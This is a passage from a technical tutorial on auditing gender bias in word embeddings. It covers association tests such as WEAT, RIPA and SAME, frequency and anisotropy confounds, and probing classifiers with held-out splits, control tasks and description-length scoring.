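RIPA keeps the vectors' lengths because rescaling them would break the link between the embedding and the text's word statistics. Word2vec's skip-gram algorithm and GloVe both implicitly factorize a table of statistics on how often words occur together, and the dot product of two vectors approximates an entry in that table. A researcher can therefore compare a word's gender association in the embedding with the association expected from the text. Using RIPA, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that skip-gram does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they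 are in the training text. It does amplify the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and for words like "queen" that have a gender by definition.

That result is useful, and WEAT could not have produced it. But RIPA's justification applies only to embeddings that factorize such a table, which excludes the vectors from modern language models. RIPA also doesn't solve the problem of word choice. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between the ten pairs was 0.42 for RIPA, slightly worse than for WEAT's association score. For example, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man.

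How a researcher pairs the words can also affect the result. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) therefore computes RIPA for every combination of a male and a female word and reports the minimum, median and maximum. If a researcher instead combines many pairs into one direction by taking their first principal component, a few unusual pairs can dominate it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, took 25 pairs in BERT and found that the component mostly reflected two that differed greatly from the rest. Without those two, it represented the other 23 much better. Anyone using a gender direction should therefore check how well it correlates with each pair's difference vector.

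### Word frequency

Vector length also creates a problem for WEAT. In word2vec and GloVe, the squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a difference in frequency between "he" and "she" can look like a difference in association.

Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 1 and a dot product of 1.2 with both "he" and "she". If "he" is more frequent and has length 4, while "she" has length 3, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.40. The association score is −0.10, as strong a lean toward women as "wedding" had in the eight-word example. RIPA would give zero because the two dot products are equal.

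Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, WEAT scores such a word as neutral only if the two gender words are equally frequent. They add that this requirement often goes unnoticed with gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts. There is less reason to expect similar frequencies for two lists of first names, or for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

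A word's frequency also affects its measured gender bias. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that skip-gram and GloVe tend to show a male bias for frequent words, and that GloVe tends to show a female bias for rare ones. They then randomly shuffled the words of the training text and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys the information about which words occur together, and with it any real association. The pattern remained, which is strong evidence that it comes from the measurement rather than the text.

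They compared these results with a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which needs no embedding:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here *p(w,c)* is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. A bias measure can subtract a word's PMI with female words from its PMI with male words. This measure did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. It is a good choice for studying bias in a text, but only a point of comparison for auditing an embedding, because it is computed from the text and would miss any bias the algorithm added.

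Research had linked WEAT scores from regional social media to anti-Black attitudes in the same regions. According to *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), the scores mostly measured how rare Black names were. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words and frequent words near positive ones. Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live, so those regions appeared to have more hostile language. The scores predicted regional attitudes only because both were related to the make-up of the population.

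A correlation with real-world data does not prove that an association score is valid. For gender, the basic precaution is to compare how often the words in all four lists appear in the training text and replace words until the frequencies roughly match. If that text isn't available, frequencies from a similar collection are a reasonable substitute. Shuffling the training text is a more convincing check, but it requires retraining the embedding, which usually only its developer can do.

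### Too few words

Many WEAT lists have only eight words, so chance alone can produce sizeable effects. When the target words are divided at random into two sets of *n*, *d_W* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), if the formula uses the sample standard deviation. That is 0.5 for eight words per set and 0.71 for four. An effect size of 0.5, which the usual labels for Cohen's *d* would call medium, is therefore not unusual for two random groups of eight words.

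Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, argue that a more basic problem is that WEAT averages the cosines before testing them. In the earlier example, the association score of "executive" was 0.12, and its cosines with the four male names ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. The score would also be 0.12 if the cosine were 0.29 for every male name and 0.17 for every female one. The second case would be much better evidence of a general association with gender, but WEAT would treat the two alike.

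They illustrated this by simulating tests with eight words per set, drawing every cosine at random from the same distribution. One simulated dataset had an effect size of 1.27 and a two-sided *p*-value of 0.0086, although the average association scores of the two groups differed by only about 0.05. The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because they picked it for being unusual, and any valid test will give a *p*-value below 0.01 for about one in a hundred datasets of pure noise. It does show that a large effect size can come from small differences with no visible pattern in the individual cosines.

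Their alternative models each pair of words separately. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Take a gender word such as "she" and measure its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from many other words.
2. Sort those words into four classes: stereotypes of that gender, stereotypes of the other gender, ordinary words about people, and neutral words.
3. Estimate the gender word's average distance from each class. At the same time, estimate the average for each class over all gender words, on the assumption that individual words vary around it.
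4. Report a range that contains each average with 89% probability, instead of a single score.

The two control classes are an improvement on WEAT, which has nothing comparable. In both GloVe and the Google News vectors, gender words were about as close to stereotypes of the other gender as to stereotypes of their own. Both kinds of stereotype were much closer to gender words than neutral words were, but in GloVe they were no closer than ordinary words about people. So part of the similarity between "she" and a stereotype may exist because both concern people.

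Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists of the usual length seldom justify a claim of systematic bias. This may be too cautious, because they mainly judge by whether the ranges for two classes overlap. They admit this is crude, and two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the averages is well established. On the other hand, the model has no term for each attribute word, so it treats pairs that share one as independent, which probably makes the ranges too narrow. They tested it only on fixed word vectors but see no obstacle in principle to using it with language models.

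Longer lists are a simpler remedy, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also recommend. With 50 words per set, the standard deviation of *d_W* under random division falls to 0.2. But it is hard to find 50 words that clearly belong to the category, and weaker examples would change what the test measures.

### Different patterns behind the same score

Because *d_W* is a difference between differences, very different patterns can produce the same value. Wolfe and colleagues designed their Multilevel Embedding Association Test, ML-EAT, to separate them. It reports three levels of results:

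- Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
- Level 2 gives each target set its own effect size. It is SC-WEAT with a whole set of words in place of one: the test averages each attribute word's cosines with the target set, then compares the averages for *A* and *B*.
- Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four combinations of target and attribute sets.

At Level 2, each of the two target sets can lean significantly toward *A*, lean significantly toward *B*, or show no significant lean, so there are nine possible patterns. Here are the three original gender tests on GloVe, with significant results in bold. The *d_W* values differ by up to 0.01 from those in the original paper.

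| Targets (X vs Y) | Attributes (A vs B) | *d_W* | X alone | Y alone | Mean cosines of X with A, B | Mean cosines of Y with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male vs female names | Career vs family | **1.81** | 0.31 | **−1.39** | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.23 |
| Math vs arts | Male vs female terms | **1.05** | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |
| Science vs arts | Male vs female terms | **1.23** | **0.83** | −0.05 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.22 |

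In the first result, female names were much closer to family words than to career words, while male names were about equally close to both. This clearly supports only the second half of the common summary, "men are associated with careers and women with family". The science test was also one-sided, with science words closer to male terms and arts words about equally close to male and female terms.

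The most surprising result is from the math and arts test. Its *d_W* is above 1, even though math words are only 0.01 closer to male terms than to female terms, arts words are only 0.01 closer to female terms, and neither set leans significantly on its own. *d_W* is large because the association scores vary so little within each set. The ordering of the words may still be real, but gaps of 0.01 are weak evidence that the embedding strongly associates math with men.

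The same problem can distort comparisons over time. Wolfe and colleagues ran the math and arts test on embeddings of books from each decade since the 1810s. For the 1990s, neither math (effect size 0.38) nor arts (−0.18) had a significant effect when tested separately. But the combined effect size was 0.07 in the 1960s and 1.25 in the 1990s, which looks like a dramatic return of the stereotype.

However, a non-significant result at Level 2 doesn't prove that there is no lean. With eight words per attribute set, the standard deviation under random division is also 0.5 here, so the test could easily miss a moderate association. The nine patterns also depend on a sharp cut-off, so a small change in one *p*-value can move a test from one pattern to another. The mean cosines are more informative than the name of the pattern, and anyone who has run WEAT already has the numbers to calculate them.

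### Two requirements for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues approached the problem more formally, by asking what properties a score needs before anyone uses it to compare models or to judge whether debiasing has worked. They set two requirements:

- **Comparability.** The highest and lowest possible scores must not depend on the attribute vectors. Otherwise, a score of 0.1 could be large in one model and small in another.
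- **Trustworthiness.** The score may take its "no bias" value only if every target item is equally close to every group. Otherwise, biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

WEAT's association score meets the second requirement, since it is zero only when a word is equally close to both genders. It fails the first. If *â* and *b̂* are the averages of the attribute vectors after rescaling each to length 1, the association score can be rewritten as

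$$s(w,A,B)=\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\,\|\hat a-\hat b\|$$

A cosine can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed the distance between the two averages. In the toy embedding, "he" and "she" are 0.28 apart, so no word can have an association score above 0.28. The limit would be higher in a model where they were further apart.

The effect size, by contrast, meets the first requirement, because it always lies between −2 and 2, but fails the second. Suppose *X* contains two words with association scores of 0.10 and −0.10, and *Y* contains two others with the same scores. Both sets average zero, so *d_W* is zero, although all four words lean toward a gender. If all four scores were 0.10, *d_W* would be undefined, because the standard deviation would be zero.

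WEAT tests whether *X* and *Y* differ, so zero is the correct result here. The counterexample is a problem only for people who read a low *d_W* as a sign that an embedding is free of bias. The second requirement is also very strict. In a real embedding hardly any word is exactly as close to one gender as to the other, so by this standard nearly every set of words is biased.

In practice, WEAT's effect size, *d_W*, can be higher even when two groups are less clearly separated. Schröder and colleagues scored stereotypically male and female jobs in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using two selections of job titles. The association scores of the two groups were clearly separate with the smaller selection and overlapped slightly with the larger one, yet the effect size was higher with the larger one. This can happen because *d_W* depends on how much the scores vary within each group as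 well as on how far apart the groups are. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but should not be used to measure how large it is.

Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, instead divide the association score by the distance between *â* and *b̂*. This leaves only the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1 in any embedding. For "nurse" in the toy example, the association score is −0.2 and the distance is 0.28, which gives −0.71. The overall score for a set of words is the average of the absolute values, so opposite biases can't cancel out. The method can also handle more than two groups.

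SAME meets both requirements, but because it takes absolute values, a set in which every stereotype was reversed would have the same score as a stereotyped one. The direct bias measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same drawback. Random noise also pushes SAME's average above zero, so a researcher needs the score of some neutral words for comparison. The calculation still starts from word lists and cosines, so it is sensitive to the choice of words and to the shape of the embedding space.

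### Anisotropy

In many language models, all vectors point in roughly the same direction, a tendency called anisotropy. Ono and colleagues measured it by averaging the cosine similarities between 2,000 random vectors from each model. The average was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, so in GPT-2 two unrelated words were almost as similar as two identical ones.

The association score subtracts one average cosine from another, so a high average would do no harm if it raised every cosine equally. But a few dominant dimensions can determine most of the cosine, and words differ on those dimensions for reasons unrelated to gender. Suppose every vector in the toy embedding gains a third coordinate of 5. The cosine of "nurse" is now 0.992 with "she" and 0.985 with "he". The gap has shrunk from 0.2 to less than 0.01 but still has the right sign. If the third coordinate of "she"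 were 3 instead, and the two coordinates that contain the gender association stayed the same, the cosine between "she" and "nurse" would fall to 0.980, and "nurse" would lean toward "he".

The proposed remedy is ZCA whitening (zero-phase component analysis), which transforms the space so that no direction dominates. Ono and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. Collect up to 100,000 vectors from the model. They used words or sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
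2. Calculate the mean vector *μ* and subtract it from every vector. This removes the part that all vectors share.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the dimensions vary and how they vary together.
4. Decompose it as *Σ* = *UΛU*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are directions at right angles to each other, and the diagonal of *Λ* holds the variance along each one.
5. Divide the coordinate along each direction by the square root of its variance, so that all directions vary equally. A direction with a variance of 4 shrinks by half, and one with a variance of 0.25 doubles.
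6. Rotate back to the original axes, apply the same transformation to the words in the test, and run WEAT as usual.

In one formula, a vector *x* becomes

$$z=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

where *ε* is 0.001, a small addition that prevents division by almost zero. Many transformations equalize the variances. ZCA is the one that moves the vectors least on average, which makes it a sensible choice for someone who wants to measure the original embedding.

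Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Whitening changed whether the association was significant at the 5% level in 22 of the 70 results. Twelve associations lost significance, eight of them in tests of race, and ten gained it. The gender results are below, with significant effect sizes in bold. SimCSE is a training method that spreads vectors out more evenly.

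| Model | Mean cosine before | Career vs family | Math vs arts | Science vs arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | **1.89** → **1.81** | **0.97** → 0.09 | **1.14** → 0.59 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | **1.72** → **1.63** | **1.28** → **1.27** | **1.09** → **0.94** |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | **1.55** → **1.12** | 0.47 → **1.18** | 0.59 → **0.98** |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | **1.61** → **0.99** | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.70 |
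| BERT | 0.821 | **0.99** → **1.21** | **1.54** → **1.51** | 0.48 → **1.15** |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | **1.44** → **1.17** | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.28 → 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.30 → 0.59 | −0.58 → 0.69 | −0.54 → 0.81 |

The career and family result is significant in six of the seven models both before and after whitening. The other two tests are much less stable. GPT-2's effect size for math and arts changed sign, from −0.58 to 0.69, although neither value was significant and the change is not among the 22. After whitening, all 21 effect sizes were positive, which is the stereotyped direction.

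For GPT-2, there is good evidence that the whitened space is the better one to measure, because the original cosines reflected meaning poorly. Before whitening, the test of musical instruments and weapons gave −0.87, meaning that weapons were more strongly associated with pleasantness than instruments were. After whitening, the result reversed to 1.05. Whitening also raised the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on WordSim-353, a standard benchmark.

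The case for whitening word2vec is much weaker. It was the least anisotropic of the seven models, yet its math and arts association almost vanished, falling from 0.97 to 0.09. Whitening slightly raised its score on one similarity benchmark and slightly lowered it on two, so it isn't clear that the original association was an artefact. Whitening enlarges the directions with the least variance, which may be mostly noise, and that noise could have hidden a real association. Whitening also lowered scores on a sentence-similarity benchmark for four of the seven models, including both SimCSE models. This matters because search and matching systems usually compare whole texts.

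The count of 22 also needs some care because a result can cross the threshold without moving far, as when one of SimCSE-BERT's race tests went from 0.50 to 0.32. Ono and colleagues did not test how much their results depend on *ε* or on the text used for whitening, and none of the models is more recent than 2021. Anisotropy can vary greatly even within a family of models. Wolfe and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.18 to 0.49 in the largest. The effect size for career and family was 0.08 in the smallest and 1.17 in the largest.

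An easy way to check whether a model has the problem is to embed a few thousand unrelated texts and average the cosines between them. If the average is close to 1, an ordinary WEAT score is unreliable in either direction. The flowers-and-insects test is a helpful second check.

Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results from before and after whitening. Which matters more depends on the purpose. Whitened scores may be a better guide to what a model has learned about gender. But a search engine that ranks documents by the original cosines will reproduce any distortions in them, so an audit of it should also use the original cosines.

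## Training and testing a gender classifier

An association test measures gender only along the comparison that its word lists define. A gender classifier learns which combination of all the embedding's dimensions best separates the two genders, so it can find information that no list of names would reveal. But when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can find a pattern in almost any data, including noise.

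### The procedure

1. Choose the items and give each one a gender label.
2. Divide the items at random into a training set and a test set, keeping related items together.
3. Fit a simple classifier to the training set. The usual choice is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It learns one weight per dimension, and an item's score is the weighted sum of its coordinates.
4. Score the test items and compute the AUC, the share of woman–man pairs that the scores put in the right order, with a confidence interval.
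5. Compare the result with baselines. These should include a classifier trained on shuffled labels and one trained on simple features of the text, such as word counts.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) embedded the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept 250 dimensions for each type of document. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, predicted the applicants' self-reported gender with an AUC of 0.996 ± 0.001 on applications it had not seen.

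With so few applicants, setting aside a single test set would waste data. Islev and colleagues used nested cross-validation for their models of admission scores, and it works just as well for gender. They split the applications into ten parts and held out each part in turn. They tuned the penalty by cross-validation within the other nine parts, since tuning on the held-out part would have inflated the results. They then scored the held-out part, and repeated the process 20 times.

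The confidence interval matters most when the test set is small. In the earlier example of three women's and three men's biographies, the AUC was 8/9. There are 20 possible orders of three women and three men, and two of them give an AUC at least that high, so a classifier with no information would do as well 10% of the time. In general, the AUC of an uninformative classifier varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

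$$\sqrt{\frac{n_F+n_M+1}{12\,n_F\,n_M}}$$

If a classifier's scores are unrelated to gender, the standard error of its AUC is 0.058 when tested on 50 women and 50 men, and 0.018 when tested on 500 of each. An AUC of 0.58 could easily arise by chance in the smaller test, but in the larger one it would be strong evidence that the scores are related to gender.

To get an interval around the AUC, a researcher can draw test items at random with replacement, recompute the AUC, repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results. If some people contributed several texts, the researcher should draw people rather than individual texts. This interval reflects only the variation due to which items are in the test set. Retraining and retesting the classifier on new splits shows how much the AUC also depends on the training set.

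### What the labels stand for

When the items are people, the label is normally a recorded gender. A high AUC then means that anyone with the vectors could infer the gender of people who never disclosed it. These records vary in quality. Islev and colleagues had applicants' own answers, whereas the Bias in Bios labels come from pronouns. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used labels that annotators had assigned to 436 Twitter users from names and photographs, discarding unclear cases. This may raise the score if people who are hard for annotators to classify are also hard for a model.

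These datasets all use two gender labels. Elazar and Goldberg call this a useful approximation because many real decisions still follow binary categories. But it leaves non-binary people out of both the training and the test set, so the AUC doesn't measure how easily anyone could identify them. A deployed classifier would still score each of them on a scale from man to woman.

When a classifier is trained on words, the gender label may be grammatical. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, trained classifiers on nouns in Swedish, Danish and Dutch, whose two main genders, common and neuter, have little to do with women and men. Performance fell sharply when they removed features such as articles from the text used to train the embeddings. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) examined nouns for inanimate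 things. Classifiers were most accurate when the surrounding words kept their gendered endings, and could not reliably predict gender once those words were reduced to their dictionary forms. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that gender agreement in the surrounding words also brings nouns of the same gender closer together. So if a classifier can separate "mesa" (table, feminine) from "libro" (book, masculine) in a Spanish embedding, the embedding has picked up Spanish grammar. A high AUC on words such as "brother" and "queen", which have a gender by definition, is also not evidence of bias.

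A classifier's accuracy means something different when the labels are stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) took 5,000 words whose vectors leaned strongly toward "he" or "she" in an earlier study, such as "cigar" and "teammates" or "bridal" and "diet". They trained a classifier to predict this lean from the ELMo vectors of 1,000 of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. Average accuracy was 85.6%, so ELMo largely shares the lean of the older vectors.

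The test would have been circular if the labels had come from the same embedding as the vectors. Each label would be the sign of the word vector's dot product with "he" minus "she", so a linear classifier with that difference as its weights would get an AUC of 1. Labels from people's ratings or employment statistics avoid this problem.

### Names, pronouns and occupations

Names and pronouns make gender trivial to recover from ordinary text. Islev and colleagues therefore repeated their test on redacted applications, where language models had replaced these cues with neutral wording (for example, "they" for "he"). The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.812 ± 0.014. The remaining signal comes from subtler differences between men's and women's applications.

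Some of these differences may have nothing to do with how anyone writes about gender. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 surgeons, 85% of them men, and 1,000 nurses, 91% of them women, which are roughly the proportions in Bias in Bios. A classifier given only each person's occupation would score every nurse as more likely to be a woman than every surgeon. The nurses include 86% of the women and 10% of the men, so the AUC would be 0.88, which is higher than the result for the redacted applications.

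Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why AUC cannot show whether a gender classifier's score also depends on occupation. Let *T* be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let *N* be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. One classifier's score is *T* and another's is *T* + 0.5*N*. The second gives every woman at least 1 and every man at most 0.5, so both classifiers have an AUC of 1, even though only the second one's score changes with occupation.

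Klein tested the reverse case, in which gender is the unwanted influence on classifiers that predict occupation from the internal vectors of two language models. In the training data, 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women. For one of the models, 65 classifiers were statistically tied with the best at separating surgeons from nurses, but swapping the names, pronouns and other gendered words in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. The swaps had little net effect on classifiers trained on balanced data.

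A researcher can also take these precautions with a gender classifier, by training it on equal numbers of men and women from each occupation or by computing the AUC separately within each occupation. In the example of surgeons and nurses, the AUC within each occupation would be 0.5. The overall AUC is the right measure of whether gender is recoverable at all, because a hiring system can use occupation as a proxy for gender. The AUC within occupations measures the information about gender that the vectors contain beyond occupation.

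### Why a perfect training score means nothing

In the toy embedding, "nurse" is (0, 1) and "engineer" is (1, 0). A linear classifier with weights *a* and *b* gives "engineer" a score of *a* and "nurse" a score of *b*, so it can label the two words in any of the four possible ways, depending on the signs of *a* and *b*. A third word, "she", is at (0.6, 0.8) and has a score of 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, which must be positive when *a* and *b* are both positive, and negative when both are negative. The classifier can therefore produce only six of the eight possible labellings of the three words.

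Real embeddings have far more dimensions than this, and a short word list has few words. To give each of 16 words a chosen score in 300 dimensions, a linear classifier has to satisfy 16 equations with 300 unknowns, which is always possible if no word's vector is a linear combination of the others. The classifier can therefore perfectly separate eight career words from eight family words, or fit any of the 65,536 ways to assign two labels to the 16 words.

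Cover's theorem, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, gives the exact number of labellings that a linear classifier with no threshold can produce. For *m* points in general position in *n* dimensions, it is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

For three points in two dimensions the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, as in the toy example. All labellings are separable when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half are when there are twice as many points. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, derives a related result: if points with random labels arrive one at a time, the expected number that remain separable is twice the dimension, or 600 items in 300 dimensions. Islev and colleagues had 1,112 applications in about 1,000 dimensions, so without a penalty a linear classifier could almost certainly have separated any random division of them.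 Their AUC is informative only because it was measured on held-out applications.

Beattie and colleagues found a gap between training and test scores in their study of podcast recommendation at Spotify. They predicted gender from users' vectors, including vectors from a recommender that had not received gender as an input. A classifier trained on 400 users was 95.9% accurate on those users but 73.6% accurate on the test set. Overfitting probably explains only part of this gap, because the 400 users were those whose vectors leaned most strongly toward one gender, so they were easier to separate than typical users. With a random sample of 12,000 users, accuracy was about 83% in both training and testing. Listening habits and the recommender's other inputs were therefore enough to predict most users' gender, even though the recommender never received it.

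### Keeping related items together

A random split isn't enough if the test set contains near-copies of the training items. The classifier can then label those items correctly from memorized examples, without having learned anything about gender. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measured this memorization with classifiers that predicted the part of speech of Czech words. With fixed word vectors and 50 training sentences, a linear classifier was 98.5% accurate on words it had seen in training and 74.3% accurate on comparable words it had not. The gap shrank with more data but was still over 5 points with 30,000 sentences. With vectors that depend on context, the gap was never more than 5 points. The paper also cites an experiment by Bisazza and Tump in which classifiers predicted even a random label with high accuracy, as long as the same words appeared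 in training and testing.

For a gender classifier, "surgeon" and "surgeons" should be on the same side of the train/test split. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) therefore splits on lemmas, the dictionary forms of words. Some related words still end up on opposite sides. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), which studied a different kind of word relation, gives the example of "device" in a training set and "appliance" in the matching test set. For stereotypes, one option is to assign whole groups, such as all medical occupations, to one side.

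When the data comes from people, the training and test sets should contain different people. The dataset of 436 Twitter users contains up to 1,000 tweets from each, so splitting the tweets at random would put nearly every user in both sets, and the classifier could learn each user's favourite topics instead of anything about gender.

Résumés that exist in a male and a female version can cause the opposite error. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the nearest training item has almost the same content but the wrong label. A classifier that memorizes content will then have too low an AUC, possibly below 0.5. Both versions should therefore go in the same set.

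### Linear and non-linear classifiers

A non-linear classifier, such as a small neural network, can find patterns that a weighted sum misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes research in which a non-linear method recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. So the vectors may still contain gender information even if a linear classifier's AUC is near 0.5. But *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful classifier can recover anything computable from the input, so its success is uninformative without a baseline.

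Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed such a baseline. They trained classifiers to predict the part of speech of English words from ELMo vectors. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The only way to succeed is to recognize each word and remember its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the selectivity of the classifier:

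| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear classifier but far better at memorizing the training data. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such networks, did not reliably help, but very small hidden layers did.

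Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the embedding as well as on the classifier. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

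With AUC, selectivity is the real AUC minus the control AUC. If each item has one vector and no item appears in both the training and test sets, memorizing random labels doesn't help on the test set, so the control AUC should be about 0.5. The control is still worth running because a clearly higher value indicates a leak between the sets. The control AUC varies by chance from one shuffle to the next, so it is better to do several. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten.

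A more demanding control shuffles the labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method to check whether classifiers relied only on a vector's position in a sequence. For gender, a researcher could shuffle the labels among the surgeons and, separately, among the nurses. Each occupation keeps its proportion of women, so the control classifier can still score about 0.88 by recognizing occupations. Only the amount by which the real classifier exceeds that score is evidence of gender information beyond occupation.

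For most audits, a linear classifier is the better starting point because it is less likely to fit spurious patterns, and its weights form a direction that researchers can compare with the gender direction. A non-linear classifier is worth adding if the vectors feed into a neural network, which could use non-linear patterns that a linear classifier misses.

### Scoring by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a classifier by its final accuracy and by how much effort it needs to learn the labels. Suppose one person has the vectors and the gender labels and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors. With two genders and no other knowledge, each label takes one bit to send. A classifier can lower this number, because a label it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits.

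The receiver doesn't have the trained classifier, however. In the version called online coding, both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *K* the number of classes, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where *p_i* is the classifier trained on the first *i* blocks. The following example, with invented numbers, compares two embeddings of the same 16 biographies. To keep it simple, the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

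| Labels sent | Labels already known | Probability, embedding 1 | Bits | Probability, embedding 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 3.45 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| **Total** | | | **5.98** | | **8.67** |

The last classifier does equally well on both embeddings, but gender is easier to learn from the first. Dividing the 16 bits of the plain code by each embedding's total gives a compression of 2.7 for the first and 1.8 for the second. A higher compression means that gender is easier to extract.

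Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural network was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But description length ranked the two tasks correctly, since the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 302.

Orgad and colleagues used the method to measure gender information in the language model RoBERTa. The compression was 10.1 for the gender of the person in a biography, but only 0.96 for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, which is slightly worse than using no classifier. A version of RoBERTa with random weights reached 5.6 on the biographies, probably because even an untrained network preserves some information about which words are in the text, including "she" and "he". Without that baseline, a reader could attribute all of the 10.1 to the model's training.

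Compression isn't comparable between datasets, because the bits used to encode the first blocks make up a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. It also depends on the proportion of each group. If 90% of the labels are "man", a code that uses no gender information from the vectors needs only 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1. Overconfidence also lowers compression sharply, because encoding a correct label that the classifier gave a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

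### Testing again after debiasing

Developers sometimes train a gender classifier when they try to remove gender from an embedding. In adversarial training, the model that produces the vectors learns a main task while a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from the vectors. The training rewards the first model when the adversary fails. Once the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, the gender information appears to be gone.

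Elazar and Goldberg tested whether adversarial training had removed race and gender information from vectors by discarding the adversary and training a new classifier on the finished vectors. Their main tasks were to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user or whether its emoji were positive, and they balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one test for race, the adversary was 49.0% accurate and the new classifier 56.0%, although both had the same architecture, training data and test data. For gender, the adversary was about 50% accurate and the new classifier 58.5%. A classifier had reached 60.1% without any adversarial training, so the training had removed very little of the gender information.

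This probably happens because the first model learns to defeat one particular adversary at each moment, which is easier than removing the information. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out simple overfitting, since new classifiers also recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the data used in adversarial training. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of up to five adversaries reduced the leak in some cases, but none eliminated it. With five adversaries, a new classifier still predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy.

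These accuracies are low in absolute terms, but tweets are short, and even a model trained directly to predict gender from them reached only 67.7%. Each attempt at debiasing should be tested with a new classifier trained afterwards, never with the one used during debiasing.

### What AUC adds to accuracy, and what it leaves out

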